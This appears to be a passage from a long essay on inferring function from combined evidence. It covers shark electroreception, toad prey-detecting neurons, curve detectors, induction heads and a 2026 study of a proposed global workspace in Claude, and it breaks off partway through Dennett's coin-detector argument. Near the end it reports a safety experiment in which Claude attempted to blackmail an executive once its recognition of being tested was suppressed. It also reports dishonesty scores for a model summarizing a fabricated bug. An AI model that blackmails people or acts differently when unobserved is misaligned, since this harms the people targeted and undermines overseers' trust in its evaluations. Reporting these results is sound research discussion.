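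Before calling the ampullae electroreceptors, as many scientists would already have done, Kalmijn wanted to know whether sharks and rays encounter electric fields in their natural habitat that they can detect and, if so, whether they use them. He had partly answered the first question in 1966, when he found that a plaice, a flatfish that sharks and rays eat, slowed a ray's heartbeat from 5 to 10 centimetres away. The slower heartbeat showed that the ray detected the plaice's field, but not that it would use the field to catch the plaice.

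### Kalmijn's feeding experiments

Kalmijn answered the second question in 1971 with experiments on 15 small-spotted catsharks and three thornback rays. He kept them in plastic pools with sand on the bottom and no metal parts, since metal would have created electric fields. To make the animals search for food, he usually spread a few drops of juice from whiting, another fish, through the water.

A run lasted half an hour, with five or six animals in the pool. Kalmijn counted a response only if two observers independently judged it unmistakable. A run was positive if the animals made at least 20 well-aimed responses between them, and negative if they made none.

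| Situation | Runs | Result | Rival explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live plaice buried in sand | 8 | Sharks attacked from up to 15 cm away | Sight, for the most part |
| Plaice under a chamber made of agar, covered with sand | 6 | All positive | Sight |
| Chamber without a plaice | 3 | All negative | Attraction to the chamber or the water flowing through it |
| Pieces of whiting in the chamber | 2 | Animals searched at the water outlet and ignored the chamber roof | Smell |
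| Plaice in the chamber, with plastic film on top | 2 | Both negative; both repeats without the film positive | Water movement |
| Buried electrodes, 4 microamperes of alternating current | 3 | All positive | Any cue from a real fish |
| Buried electrodes, 4 microamperes of direct current | 3 | All positive | Any cue from a real fish |
| Buried electrodes, no current | 3 | All negative | Attraction to the electrodes themselves |

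Kalmijn made the agar, a firm jelly, with seawater so that it would conduct electricity as seawater does. Seawater flowed through the chamber and left by a tube that opened some distance away. The chamber hid the plaice completely, yet the sharks turned towards the fish from the same distance as before and tried to dig it out. They cleared the sand just above its head, where most of a plaice's electric field originates.

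The animals mostly ignored the outlet, where the flowing water carried most of the plaice's scent, which suggests they were not following the scent. When Kalmijn replaced the plaice with pieces of whiting, they searched eagerly at the outlet and swam over the chamber roof without responding. Dead whiting may not smell like live plaice, so this test alone does not rule out that the animals had smelled the plaice through the roof. But they had responded to the plaice as soon as it was in the chamber, before any scent would have had time to pass through the roof.

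Water movement was harder to rule out, because a buried plaice stirs the water as it breathes. Kalmijn covered the chamber with a plastic film about a hundredth of a millimetre thick, and the sharks stopped noticing the plaice even when they passed very close to it. He had already stiffened the chamber's roof with foam plastic, so he argued that such a thin film could hardly muffle movement much more than the roof did, but that it blocked electric current almost completely. The inference is reasonable, but he did not measure water movement with and without the film.

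Ruling out sight, smell and water movement does not prove that the sharks used electricity. Kalmijn warned that a researcher who argues by elimination might simply have failed to imagine another explanation, so he also tested the electrical explanation directly. He measured an artificial field with and without the agar chamber over it, and the measurements differed by no more than their 3% error. Then he replaced the plaice with two buried electrodes that produced a field about as strong as a plaice's. The sharks and rays attacked the sand there and dug so accurately that they uncovered the electrodes.

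The film results show that the sharks needed something the film blocked, but it could have blocked more than electricity. The electrode results show that an electric field was enough to produce the attack, though not that sharks rely on the field when a real plaice is present. Together, the two results make another explanation very unlikely. Kalmijn's use of a realistic field strength also matters, because a much stronger field might have provoked a response that no fish could, just as steering a language model too strongly can produce behavior that ordinary inputs wouldn't.

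In a final experiment, Kalmijn put a piece of whiting on the sand 5 centimetres from the buried electrodes. The smell excited the animals, but they attacked the electrodes, often swimming directly over the food to reach them. At close range, the electric field guided them more strongly than the sight or smell of food.

In *A Biological Function for Electroreception in Sharks and Rays* (2010), Hopkins suggests that the 1971 paper was convincing because it was clear and linked the laboratory to conditions in the sea. He notes that it had no tables or statistics. Several conditions had only two or three runs, but positive and negative results were defined strictly enough to be far apart. A bigger limitation is that none of its experiments involved cutting a nerve. The conclusion that sharks use their ampullae to find prey therefore combines the feeding experiments with the 1963 operations, which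 tested reactions to artificial fields.

### The claim that the gel senses temperature

In 2003, the physicist Brandon Brown revived temperature as a candidate when he published measurements in *Nature* of the gel from the ampullae. Toma, reporting on the paper, explained that mammals sense cold with ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. Brown proposed that sharks could sense cold without them because the gel itself turns a temperature difference into a voltage.

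Brown tested gel from a black-tip reef shark and a white shark. According to Scientific American, a temperature change of a tenth of a degree produced a small but significant voltage, and he suggested that sharks in the wild might detect changes as small as a thousandth of a degree. This sense could help a shark find the boundaries between warm and cold water, where prey gathers.

Fields, Fields and Fields (2007), in *Semiconductor Gel in Shark Sense Organs?*, traced the voltage to the silver electrodes used to measure it. With silver electrodes, seawater gave the same voltage as the gel. When they used carbon electrodes, or connected the gel to the instrument through salt solution so that no metal touched it, the voltage disappeared. The seawater was a control like the untrained networks in interpretability research, because it lacked the gel's supposed special property and still produced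 the result.

Metal in seawater, which had given Dijkgraaf his first clue in 1935, had now produced a false clue. Kalmijn had taken care to avoid this problem by keeping metal out of his pools and delivering his currents through metre-long tubes of seawater.

BrainFacts' *Sharks use ESP* describes the 2003 work as a temporary and mistaken revival of a theory scientists had long discarded. This is a fair description of the claim about the gel, but it goes too far if it means that temperature doesn't affect the ampullae, because Sand and Murray both found an effect. Brown (2009), in *Temperature response in electrosensors and thermal voltages in electrolytes*, acknowledges that reports about the gel conflict and that nobody has explained why ampullae removed from the animal respond so strongly to temperature.

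Three claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that the gel generates a voltage when its temperature changes, which failed to hold when researchers changed the electrodes. The second is that the ampullae respond to temperature, and nerve recordings provide good evidence for it. The third is that sharks use their ampullae to sense temperature. Testing this would take experiments like Kalmijn's, showing that sharks react to temperature differences of the size they meet in the sea and that they stop reacting when their ampullary nerves are cut.

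Kalmijn wanted to know whether the response to temperature had any use. He developed a way to record from the ampullary nerves of free-swimming sharks and got promising early results, but had too few animals to continue in Utrecht. *Bacterial diversity in the jelly of shark Ampullae of Lorenzini* still lists changes in temperature and salinity among the things the organs detect. The evidence for the electric sense doesn't rule this out, since an organ can have more than one function.

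### Worms and antiworms

Researchers knew of the ampullae and needed to find out what they sensed. The German neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert instead started with a behaviour, the common toad's ability to recognise prey, and looked for the part of the brain responsible.

A hungry toad turns towards moving prey, follows it, looks at it with both eyes, snaps, swallows and wipes its mouth. Toads rarely turn towards things that don't look like prey, so the number of turns per minute measures how much an object resembles prey to a toad.

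Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, compared this behaviour with the activity of nerve cells. Their dummies were black stripes, 2.5 millimetres wide and 2.5 to 25 millimetres long, moving against a white background. They called a stripe a "worm" when it moved lengthwise and an "antiworm" when it stood upright and moved sideways.

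Toads turned towards worms much more often than towards antiworms. Making a worm longer increased the response, within limits, while making an antiworm longer reduced it. The worm and the antiworm were the same stripe, with the same size, darkness and contrast, so the toads must have been using the stripe's shape in relation to its direction of movement. The preference also held across different directions, speeds and distances.

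The team expressed the preference as

D = (R_W − R_A) / (R_W + R_A)

Here R_W is the average response to a worm and R_A the average response to an antiworm of the same length. If a cell fired 30 times a second for a worm and 10 times for an antiworm, *D* would be 20/40, or 0.5. *D* is 1 if the toad or cell responds only to the worm, and −1 if it responds only to the antiworm.

The team then recorded from six classes of cell in paralysed toads. The cells were in the retina, the midbrain's tectum, and the pretectum, a region just in front of the tectum. For each class, the team calculated how closely the cells' average response followed the toads' behaviour as the stripes got longer.

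| Cell class | Location | Cells recorded | Correlation for antiworms | Correlation for worms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | Pretectum | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5(1) | Tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5(2) | Tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the antiworm column distinguishes the classes. T5(2) cells matched the behaviour best, but each correlation is based on only five stripe lengths, so the difference between 0.8 for R2 and 0.9 for T5(2) is not strong evidence by itself. T5(2) cells also responded more strongly to worms than to antiworms of equal length, as the toads did. This is better evidence, and the correlations can't show it because they were calculated separately for each kind of stripe.

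Ewert and colleagues distinguished cells sensitive to shape, cells that select between shapes as the toad does, and cells specific to one shape. Several classes were sensitive and T5(2) was selective, but none was specific to worms. The team warned that T5(2) cells might have other properties that nobody had measured. The retina begins to sort objects by shape, as Lettvin and colleagues had concluded from recordings in frogs, but it does not fully make the distinction that toads do.

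In a 1976 review, Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls doubted that cells in either the retina or the tectum could recognise prey. Ewert and colleagues replied that the review had misreported their data, partly by saying they had found a correlation between T5(1) cells and prey-catching when they never had.

### Lesions and stimulation in the toad's brain

A correlation between an area's activity and behaviour is weak evidence that the area contributes to that behaviour, as work on the monkey area LIP showed. Ewert's group therefore also recorded from freely moving toads. A T5(2) cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned towards a 20-millimetre stripe moving past as a worm. The cell fired very weakly when the same stripe moved past as an antiworm, and the toad didn't turn.

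The researchers then used an already implanted electrode to destroy part of the pretectum on the same side of the brain, and tested the same cell again. The cell now responded strongly to the antiworm, and the toad turned towards it. The lesion had made both the cell and the toad lose the same distinction at the same time.

Cut fibres probably do not explain the effect, because injections of kainic acid, which spares fibres passing through, had similar results. A general increase in excitability is harder to rule out. After the lesion, the cell also fired without a stimulus and responded to a larger part of the visual field. Lesioned toads misjudged distances and tried to catch large objects and even images that moved only because the toads themselves were moving.

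Other evidence led Ewert to conclude, more specifically, that the pretectum inhibits T5(2) cells when an object extends too far across its direction of movement. This inhibition would help toads recognise worms by suppressing their response to everything else. TH3 cells in the pretectum, which prefer antiworms and large objects, send fibres to the tectum, and stimulating the pretectum electrically weakens the tectum's response to signals from the eye.

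Ewert had also tried to produce the behaviour artificially. *Networks with evolutionary potential* (1987) cites two of his 1967 papers on electrical stimulation of the toad's midbrain, one of them on activating the sequence of prey-catching movements. Such experiments can show that the midbrain can set off prey-catching without prey. They cannot isolate the effect of T5(2) cells, because an electrode excites many kinds of cell at once.

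Lesions elsewhere showed why researchers should not look for a single worm detector. Damage to the striatum, in the forebrain, stops toads catching visible prey altogether. Ewert's explanation is that the striatum normally inhibits the pretectum, and that without this inhibition the pretectum suppresses the tectum whatever the toad is looking at. On this account, the lesion result does not show that the striatum recognises prey.

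A T5(2) cell's response to a worm also depends on the toad's hunger, the season and the toad's experience. The cells respond extremely weakly to stripes when a toad is full or during the mating season. Hand-fed toads can learn to treat a moving hand as prey, and damage to another part of the forebrain restores their original preferences.

The tectum also contains at least seven types of cell that send signals to the brain's motor areas. By 1997, Ewert was arguing that combinations of these types, rather than any one of them, determine whether a toad turns, snaps or flees. From work with salamanders, Dicke and Roth had proposed a simpler arrangement in which each type of tectal cell largely passes on the signal of one type of retinal cell. Ewert objected that three separate channels could not explain how toads combine information about shape and movement, or why damage to the pretectum changes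 what the tectum responds to. His account fits the lesion results better, but how the motor areas process such combinations was still unknown.

The evidence justifies saying that T5(2) cells, aided by the pretectum, help toads distinguish prey from other moving objects. Philosophers still disagree about what the cells represent.

### What each discipline contributed

Researchers used anatomy to decide where to look and to make their experiments precise. Dijkgraaf and Kalmijn needed a map of the shark's nerves to cut the fibres from the ampullae while sparing those from the lateral line. In toads, tracing fibres from the pretectum to the tectum gave Ewert a route by which the pretectum could inhibit the tectum. A lesion alone could not have shown that route.

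Recording showed what each component could detect. Only recording could show that a single ampulla responds to a millionth of a volt per centimetre, or that toads' cells begin to distinguish worms from antiworms before the toads move. But recording also kept touch, temperature and salinity plausible as functions of the ampullae for decades.

Behavioural experiments showed which of these sensitivities the animals used. The zoologist Stephen Kajiura told American Scientist that Kalmijn's advance was to study whole, living animals instead of isolated tissue. Ewert judged the toads' cells by comparing their responses with the toads' behaviour. Without that comparison, T5(2) would have been one of several cell classes with an unexplained preference for certain stripes.

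Neuroethologists also had to measure the physical environment, because an animal can't use a signal that never reaches it. Such measurements can also suggest untested functions. Tidal currents in the English Channel produce electric fields of up to 0.25 microvolts per centimetre, 25 times the weakest field that slowed a ray's heartbeat. Kalmijn pointed out in 1971 that sharks and rays might use such fields to navigate, but that nobody yet knew whether they did.

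Laboratory experiments could not show whether wild sharks use electric fields to hunt when many other signals are present. In 1981, Fields and his wife, together with Kalmijn and Gail Heyer, lowered a T-shaped device from a fibreglass boat at night. It had electrodes at both ends of the crossbar and released ground fish from the middle. One person switched on the electrodes at a randomly chosen end, while an observer who didn't know which end was active watched the sharks. One great blue shark swam straight towards the smell, then swerved at the last moment and bit the active end. Over the summer, sharks strongly preferred the active electrodes to both the inactive ones and the source of the smell.

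Later studies found other uses for the electric sense. Stingrays use it to find mates, and shark embryos stop moving inside their egg cases when they detect an electric field, which may hide them from predators. "Detects prey" is therefore too narrow a description of the ampullae's function, and "detects weak electric fields" is safer.

The claim that sharks have ampullae because sensing electric fields helped their ancestors is about selected function. None of these experiments tests it directly, and the best evidence for it comes from comparing species. Hopkins says that research on sharks also helped explain how the powerful electric organs of some fish could have evolved gradually, a problem that had troubled Darwin. If fish could already sense the electric fields of their prey, weak organs for producing such fields could have been useful from the start.

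The arrangement and number of pores also vary with how species feed. Newton and colleagues report that pores are usually densest around the mouth, where a shark needs to aim its final strike. Angel sharks and wobbegongs, which lie on the seabed and ambush prey above them, have most of their pores on top. Stingrays that eat buried animals have more underneath. Basking sharks, which filter plankton and don't aim at individual prey, have about 300 pores, compared with up to about 3,000 in scalloped hammerheads.

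We would expect this pattern if natural selection shaped the organ partly for catching prey. It would be hard to explain if the ampullae had evolved to measure temperature, which matters as much to a basking shark as to a hammerhead. But related species also resemble one another because they share ancestors. Bull sharks have almost as many pores as scalloped hammerheads but lack the hammer-shaped head, and Newton and colleagues suggest that shared ancestry may be the reason.

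## Combined evidence in artificial networks

Kalmijn combined feeding experiments with nerve cuts to argue that sharks have an electric sense, and these two methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Interpretability researchers also combine methods, but they usually apply all of them to one model with one set of prompts. Agreement between two results is weaker evidence if a single mistake could have produced both.

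### When agreement counts

Scientists have long used several methods to "triangulate" on the same thing, but Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, observed that they had seldom studied the practice itself. He began by quoting the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared good reasoning to a cable, which can hold even if each fibre is slender, rather than to a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. He also quoted the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Corfield (2008), in *Mathematical Robustness*, quotes Wimsatt's later definition of robust things as those that people can detect, measure, derive or produce in a variety of independent ways.

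The independence of the methods matters more than their number. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jittering in water, they might have been alive. He ruled that out by observing the same motion in inorganic particles. Later experimenters changed the fluid, the container and the surroundings, and each change ruled out another explanation. Repeating the original observation of pollen would not have ruled out any of these explanations.

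Odds show how much a second test adds. Suppose a researcher starts by giving a claim odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 0.2. A result that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by 5:

1/4 × 5 = 5/4, a probability of 5/9, or 0.56

A second, independent result of the same strength multiplies them by 5 again:

1/4 × 5 × 5 = 25/4, a probability of 25/29, or 0.86

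If the second test only repeats the first, it is positive whenever the first was, whether or not the claim is true. It therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 0.56.

Most pairs of methods fall in between. Suppose a true claim passes every test and a false claim passes each test 20% of the time, which gives the same 5 to 1 ratio. Suppose also that half of those false passes come from a flaw that all the tests share, such as a badly chosen set of prompts.

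| Tests that agree | No shared flaw | Shared flaw behind half the false passes | Same test repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 10 | Over 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

If the tests share the flaw, the probability never rises above 0.71, however many of them agree. After two such tests, a third one raises it from 0.69 to 0.71, while an equally strong test without the flaw would raise it to 0.92.

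### How independent are probing, patching and ablation?

Each method can produce false positives in its own way. A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Patching along a direction can activate a normally dormant path. Ablation can do damage because the replacement value causes errors in later components.

These errors can share a cause. In the three-unit network, patching along the direction halfway between B and C moved the output from 0 to 0.5. A probe along the same direction would detect stripes perfectly. Both results depend on the unused signal in B, so the probe adds little to the evidence from patching. Setting B and C to zero leaves the output correct, which shows that the network was not using this direction.

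Poorly chosen prompts can undermine all three methods at once. If every striped picture shows a zebra, then probing A, patching A, and ablating A and C together cannot show whether A signals stripes or zebras. A fourth method applied to the same pictures would have the same problem.

The way researchers choose components can also make their evidence less independent. If they pick the heads with the largest ablation effects and then patch those heads on the same prompts, a chance feature of the prompts can inflate both results. Choosing heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another largely avoids this.

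When methods disagree, one negative result doesn't always refute a claim. Ablating a component can have little measurable effect because other components compensate (self-repair), even when patching correctly shows that the component carries a signal.

Besides studying a network's activations, researchers can examine its weights, follow its training or build a copy of the proposed mechanism. They have used each of these methods to study neurons that detect curves or attention heads that copy.

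### Curve detectors

In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether neurons in image classifiers respond to properties that people can name. *Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues, addressed this dispute by closely studying one simple candidate, neurons that seem to detect curves. The team had found such neurons in every vision model it had explored in detail. It concentrated on InceptionV1, a Google classifier in which each of these neurons responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation.

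*Zoom In* (2020), an earlier article from the same group, proposed looking for algorithms in the connections between neurons. The group's articles offer seven kinds of evidence about the curve neurons.

| Evidence | Result | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Images computed to activate a neuron as much as possible | The images contain curves | A coincidence in a collection of photographs |
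| Photographs that activate the neuron | Strong responses to clear curves, weaker ones to imperfect or tilted curves | Judging by artificial images alone |
| Drawn curves, lines and corners | Strong responses only to curves near the preferred orientation | Something that accompanies curves in photographs |
| Photographs turned step by step | As one neuron's response fades, the neuron for the next orientation takes over | A response to the object rather than the curve |
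| Weights into the neuron | They combine simpler detectors arranged along a curve | A poor choice of test images |
| Weights out of the neuron | They lead to detectors for shapes that involve curves, such as circles | Assuming that nothing later uses the signal |
| A network built by hand | Its neurons respond much like the originals | A plausible account of the weights that wouldn't work |

The first four all examine what activates these neurons. Because they use different stimuli, together they make it very likely that curves are what activates them. They cannot rule out a rare second stimulus that nobody has tried, as *Zoom In* acknowledges, and none of them measures how the neurons' activity affects the rest of the network.

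Reading the weights doesn't depend on choosing good test images, but it still depends partly on recording. A weight in the first layer connects to the image, so its role is fairly clear, but a weight in a later layer connects to another neuron, and researchers can interpret it only if they know what that neuron responds to.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested its account of the weights by building a network from it. The researchers wrote a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, following their description of the algorithm instead of copying the trained values. They then showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the responses of the artificial curve neurons approximated those in the trained network.

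This is a demanding test, because neurons built from a seriously mistaken account would probably have responded to the wrong shapes. The result shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves. Matching responses alone don't show that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, since different circuits can produce the same behaviour, but the researchers had derived the algorithm from InceptionV1's weights.

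The evidence is weaker on what the curve neurons contribute to classifying images. A neuron's outgoing weights show which later neurons could use its signal, but not how much the final answer depends on it. The group tested this dependence directly for a different detector, one for heads and necks facing right. When they removed it, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

### Induction heads

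An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, the head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and raises the score of "Lovelace".

This requires two heads in different layers. At "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer records that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "Lovelace". An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this because it has no earlier layer to make the record.

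In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as

score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

A more negative score means more in-context learning. The team called its evidence preliminary and indirect, and divided it into six arguments.

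| Argument | Kind of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form at the point in training when in-context learning suddenly improves | Correlational | Small and large |
| Changing the architecture so that the heads can form more easily shifts the improvement to match | Intervention on training | Small |
| Ablating the heads greatly reduces in-context learning | Causal | Small |
| Some of the same heads also match translated or loosely similar text | Observational | Large |
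| The weights explain how the heads copy | Mechanistic | Small |
| Large models resemble small ones in the other measurements | Analogy | Small to large |

The second argument addresses a weakness in the first. Induction heads and in-context learning might appear at the same time because some third change in the network causes both. The team therefore altered the architecture so that each position's key, which attention heads use to find that position, included some of the previous token's key. One-layer models could then form induction heads, and their in-context learning also improved suddenly. This makes a coincidence unlikely, although the alteration might also have helped other mechanisms that need to know the previous token.

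Ablation gave the most direct evidence, but changes in the in-context learning score can be hard to interpret. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. The score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a model with losses of 2.6 and 3.0 scores −0.4. Removing a head that helps with ordinary prediction might raise these losses to 2.7 and 3.3. The score would then be −0.6, which looks like an improvement even though the model does worse at both positions. The researchers suggest that in-context learning can predict some of the tokens that ordinary prediction normally handles, and so takes over when ordinary prediction gets worse.

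The results are easiest to interpret in small models without MLPs. In these models, the part of the output that bypasses the attention heads depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. If each head's attention pattern is also frozen, the heads' contributions are nearly additive. They aren't in models with MLPs, because an MLP might use two heads but work reasonably well with either one alone.

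The evidence was strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but mainly correlational for large models, which matter most. The team had not ablated induction heads in its largest models, so the claim about them relied on the assumption that in-context learning works the same way there as in small models.

Yin and Steinhardt tested that assumption in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) by comparing induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, if a prompt lists countries with their capitals, function vector heads encode something like "give the capital", which later layers can apply to the next country. Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind of head in 12 language models and measured few-shot learning, which is how well a model does a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Few-shot learning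 depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models.

Few heads were both induction heads and function vector heads, and the function vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers. But each group also scored fairly high on the test used to identify the other. A high induction score is therefore weak evidence that copying is a head's main contribution.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. They speculate that induction helps a network learn the more complex mechanism that eventually drives few-shot learning. If that is right, Olsson and colleagues correctly identified what forms during the sudden improvement, but not everything that large models rely on after training. Ablating heads in larger models could expose this error, but observing the same coincidence in more models would not, because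 induction heads would form at that point in all of them.

This revises the original claim without refuting it. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve through a text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks demonstrated by examples. Induction heads could matter a lot for the first measure and less for the second. The results from small models without MLPs still hold.

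### A proposed global workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of its Claude models by Gurnee and colleagues. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes that work largely separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts an image that pops into someone's head with the unnoticed processing that adjusts their posture. Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models have a similar division of labour, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

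Their main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they calculate how a very small change in the activations there would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. They average this over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, *J*, and apply it to an activation *h*:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the result, and *W* is the table the model normally uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The output ranks tokens by how much *h* would, on average, incline the model to produce them at some point. Each token also has its own direction in the layer, called a J-lens vector. The J-space consists of activations that can be made by combining a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

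Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the amounts of activity along the "spider" and "ant" vectors changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps made the expected new answer the top-ranked one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

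The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without changing any reasoning. To test this, the team also swapped the answers' own vectors. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it works out "8".

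To test whether the J-space is special, Gurnee and colleagues also found concept directions without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about each concept. They split each direction into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, then swapped each part separately. They used two tasks, one in which the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and named it, and one consisting of 90 two-step questions.

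| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five (%) | New answer ranked first in two-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part of the direction | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the J-space activity held at its normal value | 0 | 6 |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the direction's variance in the naming task and about 10–15% in the two-step questions, yet it produced most of the effect. The naming result is less surprising, since the lens selects directions that make the model produce particular words. The two-step result is better evidence because the swap has to produce a different word from the one whose vector changed.

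Other experiments tested which tasks need the J-space. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so that task evidently used information about the language from outside the J-space.

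The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to produce. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected tasks such as classifying sentiment. This is a single dissociation, and any damage might affect easy tasks less. The Spanish experiment is more persuasive on this point because both of its tasks depend on the same fact about the same passage.

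The weights provided another kind of evidence. From the middle layers on, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads seemed specialised for copying J-space content from one token to another. When the team planted a concept in the model's activations and asked what it detected, the model named the concept in 54% of trials. Ablating the copying heads lowered that to 9%, while ablating random heads in the same layers did not lower it. On ordinary text, ablating the copying heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

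### Shared dependence on the lens

Reading, swapping, ablation and weight analysis are different methods, but here nearly all of them use J-lens vectors, so an inaccurate lens could distort all the results together. The team acknowledges that the lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and that it shows almost nothing in the first third of the network. The early layers may have no such content, or the lens may fail to read it.

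In an experiment that did not depend on the lens, the team blended the input numbers for two country names in varying proportions, then measured how close each layer's activation was to that for either country alone. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From just over a third of the way through the network, about where the lens begins to show clear content, the activation switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. Global workspace theory predicts this kind of switch, called ignition.

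In a further test, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write about honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then had it summarize, without interruptions, work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. Removing the J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. Although the effect of training is independent of the lens, the claim that it works through the J-space relies on the lens.

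Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, and some raised related concerns in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The commentators include Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In an early draft, they asked for tests of ignition. They welcomed the blending results, which the team added later, but still regard ignition as not fully demonstrated.

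In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims of increasing strength: that some representations are available for report and reasoning, that these form a unified stream, and that the stream has the structure described by global workspace theory. They consider the evidence strong for the first claim but not conclusive for the second. One reason is that the lens selects vectors for their influence on the output, so it is not surprising that they also have large effects inside the model, and these effects might come from many separate mechanisms. On the third, they note that the theory describes a workspace connecting specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules.

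Erik Hoel makes a harsher criticism in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. He argues that the whole study depends on the J-space, which he considers an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness, and that none of the controls addresses this. According to *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, he also objects that the team dropped most requirements for a workspace except those that come naturally with being able to report something. These objections mainly concern the comparison with consciousness and do much less to explain why exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs.

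### A partial replication

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the linear probes for the Othello model, contributed a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They used 25 short texts to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Dividing the layers into bands | Similar bands, but less distinct |
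| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Swapping the middle step of a factual question | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Not replicated |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda says the failures may come from experimental errors or a less capable model. He suspects that the factual questions were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris are so close together in Qwen's activations that swapping one acts partly like swapping the other. This is plausible, but it means the factual questions in Qwen give little support to the claim that models reason through hidden middle steps. Most of the evidence for that claim still comes from Claude, where swapping the middle step took effect before swapping the answer did.

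Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens gives an imperfect view of it. He is more cautious about one of the study's safety experiments, in which Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive. When the team removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

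Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test helped prevent the blackmail. Nanda points out that the ablation may only have made the model less likely to write "this is a test". A model's later reasoning depends on what it has already written, so leaving out those words could change its behaviour even if its internal recognition of the test had no direct effect.

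## Dennett's argument that function has no single right answer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted what the researchers in the previous sections assumed, that a component has a function and that good experiments can find it. In his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, he argued that we can't make sense of claims about function if we expect "one, determinate, right answer to the question: What is it for?" He concluded the same about content, because he thought that what a state is about depends on what it is for.

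### The coin detector

Dennett's main example is the part of an American soft-drink machine that tells quarters from other objects. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. A metal slug with the right weight and size can also put the detector into state Q. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Accepting a slug is a mistake only because the people who built, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters. The laws of physics explain both acceptances in the same way.
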